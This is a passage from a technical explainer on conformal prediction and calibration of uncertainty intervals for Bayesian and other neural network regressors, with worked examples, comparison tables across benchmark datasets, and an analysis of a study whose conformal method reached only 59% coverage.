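Using n + 1 instead of n matters most for small calibration sets. With 20 points and a 95% target, using n would select the 19th smallest score and give an average coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. The corrected rule selects the largest score and gives 95.2%. With fewer than 19 points, even the largest score is too small for a 95% target, so the interval has to be infinite.

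### What the guarantee averages over

The counting argument requires the held-out observations and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but measurements from a machine that is slowly wearing out do not.

The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average across inputs rather than at each input (pointwise). Deliu and Liseo explain this limit by citing a theorem that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees pointwise coverage for every possible distribution must give intervals of unlimited width.

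Coverage also varies between calibration sets. With 99 points and a 95% target, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, and about one calibration set in 40 gives coverage below 90%. With 999 points, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

A user who will calibrate only once may want a stronger guarantee. Taking the 98th smallest of 99 scores, instead of the 95th, gives at least 95% coverage for about 96% of calibration sets, but widens the intervals. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Fundus Image-based Visual Acuity Assessment with PAC-Guarantees*, applied this kind of guarantee to predictions of eyesight from photographs of the retina. They trained mean-variance networks and multiplied each predicted standard deviation by a constant, chosen on about 11,000 held-out images so that coverage would be at least 70% with 99.999% confidence. Test coverage averaged between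 71% and 72% for all four networks, compared with 69% to 70% for ordinary split conformal intervals.

### Calibrating a Bayesian network

The simplest score for a BNN is the absolute error divided by the standard deviation σ(x) of the posterior predictive distribution. The interval is then μ(x) ± qσ(x), where μ(x) is the predicted mean. If the BNN's distribution is normal and correct, q will be close to 1.96 for a 95% interval. If q is 3, the predicted spread was about a third too small.

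A single multiplier corrects the overall scale of the intervals but leaves their relative widths unchanged. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 days everywhere, and the model standard deviation is 1 day at half the inputs and 3 days at the other half. If the user leaves the noise out of the intervals, calibration has to multiply the model standard deviation by 6.8 to reach 95% coverage on average. The intervals are then ±6.8 days at the first half, which cover 90% of outcomes, and ±20.3 days at the second, which cover almost 100%. The correct intervals are ±8.1 and ±9.8 days, so the calibrated ones are 52% too wide on average.

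This mistake may have affected the BNNs that Jang and colleagues used for comparison, since the description of their intervals doesn't mention a noise draw. The intervals ran from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile of sampled predictions but covered only 49% and 52% of test images.

The predictive density can also serve as the score, with high values now meaning good agreement. With 99 held-out points and a 95% target, the cutoff is the fifth smallest density, and the prediction set contains every y whose density is at least that high. Deliu and Liseo find these values of y by searching a grid. If the distribution has two peaks, the set may consist of two separate ranges.

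Using the same density cutoff for every input gives too little coverage where the noise is large, even with a perfect model, because it minimizes average width for the chosen average coverage. Losses built on those two quantities have the same problem. Scoring y by the total predictive probability of all values with a higher density than y avoids it, because the score has the same distribution at every input if the model is right.

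### Calibrating trained bounds

Conformalised quantile regression starts from a network's lower and upper bounds, L and U. The score is the larger of L − y and y − U, which is negative when y is inside the interval. The corrected interval runs from L − q to U + q.

If the network predicts 50 to 70 days and the machine fails on day 72, the score is 2. If it fails on day 61, the score is −9. A q of 1.5 widens the interval to 48.5–71.5 days. A negative q narrows the intervals.

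This correction changes every interval by the same number of days, whereas scaling a BNN's spread changes every interval by the same percentage. Deliu and Liseo point out that the bounds can also be percentiles of a posterior predictive distribution. This makes it possible to compare a BNN and a direct network after the same correction.

### Recalibrating the whole distribution

The 2018 method of Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon corrects every level at once. It records the level p at which each held-out observation fell in its predicted distribution, so an observation at the predicted 90th percentile has p = 0.9. The method then fits an increasing curve R(p) to the share of held-out observations at or below each level. If 80% are at or below their predicted 90th percentile, R(0.9) is 0.8. The corrected cumulative distribution is R applied to the original one.

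Recalibration can correct the shape of a predicted distribution if it is wrong in the same way at every input. For the exponential noise used earlier, scaling a normal model's interval to 95% coverage still leaves its lower bound below any possible observation. Recalibration would instead set the bounds at the model's 16.5% and 99.6% quantiles, which gives the correct equal-tailed 95% interval.

Kuleshov and colleagues showed that the method gives calibrated distributions when there are enough held-out data. For small samples, this guarantee is weaker than the conformal one. The method also needs predicted distributions wide enough to include the correct bounds. If a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the truth is 2, the correct upper bound is 3.92 model standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 1,000 draws from the model is typically only about 3.2 above it, so relabelling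 the percentiles of those draws can't reach the bound, although multiplying the spread can.

### Width once coverage is equal

After calibration, methods differ mainly in how wide their intervals are and in which inputs get the wider ones. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on 12 datasets. Its Bayesian method was the Laplace approximation, which uses a normal distribution over the weights, centred on the trained network's weights, as in MacKay's early work.

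The table shows results for 95% intervals, with half the training data held back for calibration. Widths are percentages of the width from plain absolute errors, which is the same at every input. Coverage after calibration was between 94% and 96% for every method in the table.

| Dataset | Observations | Laplace coverage before calibration | Width, scaled by Laplace spread | Width, conformalised quantile regression |
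|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 91% | 84 | 146 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 94% | 92 | 104 |
| Energy | 768 | 93% | 99 | 207 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 94% | 97 | 111 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 95% | 97 | 90 |
| Crime rates | 1,994 | 94% | 90 | 96 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | 94% | 99 | 107 |
| Power plant | 9,568 | 96% | 100 | 99 |
| Bike hire | 10,886 | 93% | 89 | 93 |
| Facebook comments 1 | 40,948 | 98% | 90 | 59 |
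| Protein | 45,730 | 90% | 94 | 86 |
| Facebook comments 2 | 81,311 | 98% | 95 | 61 |

Scaling by the posterior spread narrowed the intervals on 11 datasets, usually by less than 12%. The Laplace model assumes constant noise, so its intervals vary in width only because of model uncertainty. This may explain why the scaling made no difference on the power-plant data, where four inputs and thousands of observations leave little model uncertainty.

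Quantile regression had its largest advantage on the Facebook data, where the noise is very skewed and varies between posts. It did worse on most of the smallest datasets, as in the earlier comparisons. However, Tailor and colleagues reused settings chosen for the ordinary network and did not tune the quantile levels, so the result of 207 on the energy data probably reflects poor training more than a limit of the method.

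### Where a good posterior still helps

Intervals with similar mean widths can differ greatly in pointwise coverage. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of inputs lie in a region with little training data. The model standard deviation is 3 in that region and negligible elsewhere.

Calibrated intervals of constant width would be ±2.21, covering 97% of observations at ordinary inputs but only 52% in the sparse region. A posterior with the right spread gives ±1.96 at ordinary inputs and ±6.2 in the sparse region, with 95% coverage in both. The mean widths are almost the same (4.42 and 4.34), but the interval scores differ more, at 6.6 for the constant intervals and 5.2 for the posterior's.

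Calibration cannot give a shallow mean-field or dropout network the extra width it lacks between clusters of data, because one multiplier applies everywhere.

### A conformal method with 59% coverage

One result in a 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues seems to contradict the guarantee. The study included a conformal method that held back 20% of each training sample for calibration. The table gives the method's average coverage over 50 training samples, with a target of 90%.

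| Training observations | Artificial | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| 50 | 93% | 95% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| 100 | 88% | 94% | 86% | 91% | 71% |
| 200 | 87% | 92% | 75% | 90% | – |
| 500 | 87% | – | 59% | 90% | – |

With 500 training observations, 100 of them held back, coverage would average 90.1% if the data were exchangeable. The concrete test set has 309 observations, so the random choice of training and test data could move that average by about 2 points either way, which cannot explain a shortfall of 31 points. The 3-point shortfall on the artificial data could be due to chance.

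Zhan and colleagues conclude that the method's coverage does not carry over uniformly across datasets. More likely, their test sets for concrete and yacht differ from the data used for training and calibration. They used the last 30% of the observations as the fixed test set for the artificial data, but do not say how they chose the test sets for the real datasets. If they also took the last rows of each file, and the file lists similar experiments together, the test set would contain cases unlike those used for training and calibration.

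Two other results fit this explanation. Increasing the training sample from 30 to 500 cases lowered dropout's CRPS by 57% on kin8nm but by only 11% on concrete, as if the extra concrete data were barely relevant to the test cases. When Tailor and colleagues used repeated cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, split conformal intervals had 89.9% coverage on concrete and 89.6% on yacht.

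A shift would also explain why coverage falls as the training sample grows. The network predicts the held-out points better, so q shrinks, but errors on the unfamiliar test cases stay large. The low coverage of dropout and ensembles on the same concrete test set may have the same cause.

A coding error is less likely to be the main cause, because the same method had 90% coverage on kin8nm. For example, if the network had trained on its own calibration points, coverage should have been too low there too. But the implementation does not fully match its description. With 30 training observations, holding out 20% gives six calibration points, and a finite 90% interval needs at least nine. The correct interval would therefore be infinite, yet the paper reports a finite mean width on the artificial data. Using the largest of six scores would give 86% coverage on average, not the 92% to 94% in the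 table.

### When new data differ from the calibration data

Whatever its cause, the concrete result shows that calibrated intervals can perform badly on data unlike the calibration set. If errors double in size after deployment, a 95% interval based on a normal distribution covers only 67% of outcomes, and the drop can't be detected from the old held-out data.

Grouped data cause a similar problem. If a random split puts readings from every jet engine in both the training and calibration sets, the intervals will be too narrow for a new engine. Holding out whole engines is safer, although the number of engines then matters more than the number of readings. If the groups are known in advance, a user can calibrate each group separately, but a 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out points from each.

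### The cost of held-out data

Holding back more data for calibration can widen the intervals, as it did in Dewolf and colleagues' study. On the concrete dataset, Tailor and colleagues' constant-width 90% intervals were 19.2 wide with half the training data held back and 17.6 with a quarter held back. But a small calibration set limits how high the coverage level can be. A quarter of the yacht training data is about 69 observations, which is too few for a 99% interval because that needs at least 99.

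Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. For each candidate value of y at the new input, it adds the input and that value to the dataset, retrains the network and computes every observation's score. The candidate stays in the interval if its score is not among the largest 5%. The guarantee still holds, but retraining for every candidate takes far too long for most networks. In a test with 500 training observations, the exact method took about 5,000 times as long as Tailor and colleagues' approximation.

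Their approximation trains the network once and uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how each error would change if the candidate were added to the training data. They show that this amounts to a conformal correction of the Laplace approximation. On the concrete data, its 95% intervals had 94.8% coverage and were 19.8 wide, compared with 24.5 for split conformal prediction with half the data held back. However, the approximation loses the coverage guarantee, and its coverage on the protein data was only 93.0%.

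### Bayesian scores with a conformal guarantee

Deliu and Liseo describe another shortcut for sampled BNNs, which reuses the posterior samples instead of running the sampler again for each candidate y. It weights each sampled network, with parameters θ, in proportion to p(y | x, θ), the probability density that network gives to the candidate. The weighted average of the networks' predictions then approximates the predictive distribution after adding the candidate to the data.

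Peter Hoff gave a theoretical reason to use Bayesian scores. He showed that, under certain conditions, full conformal prediction with the predictive density as its score gives the smallest expected prediction set, averaged over the prior, of any method with at least the same coverage. With this method, a poor prior makes the intervals wider than necessary but does not lower their coverage.

Deliu and Liseo compared ordinary Bayesian intervals with conformal ones on a simple problem. They predicted the number of successes in 20 trials from 20 earlier counts of the same kind, with a true success rate of 70%. Strong priors pushed the coverage of the ordinary Bayesian intervals below the 90% target, while the coverage of the conformal intervals stayed above it. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior's mean was close to the true rate. The model had one unknown parameter, so the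 experiment doesn't show how much a neural network's prior would help.

Some methods with "conformal" in their name lack this guarantee. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap*, for example, does not prove coverage for finite samples. On Californian house prices, its 95% intervals had 89% coverage, compared with 95% for dropout.

The correction also changes what the 95% means. Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2025) warn in *Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* that conformal intervals may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian model. If calibration widens a BNN's 95% interval from 50–70 days to 45–75, the wider range has more than 95% probability under the posterior. The 95% now describes how often such intervals contain the true value across machines, which is usually what a maintenance planner needs.
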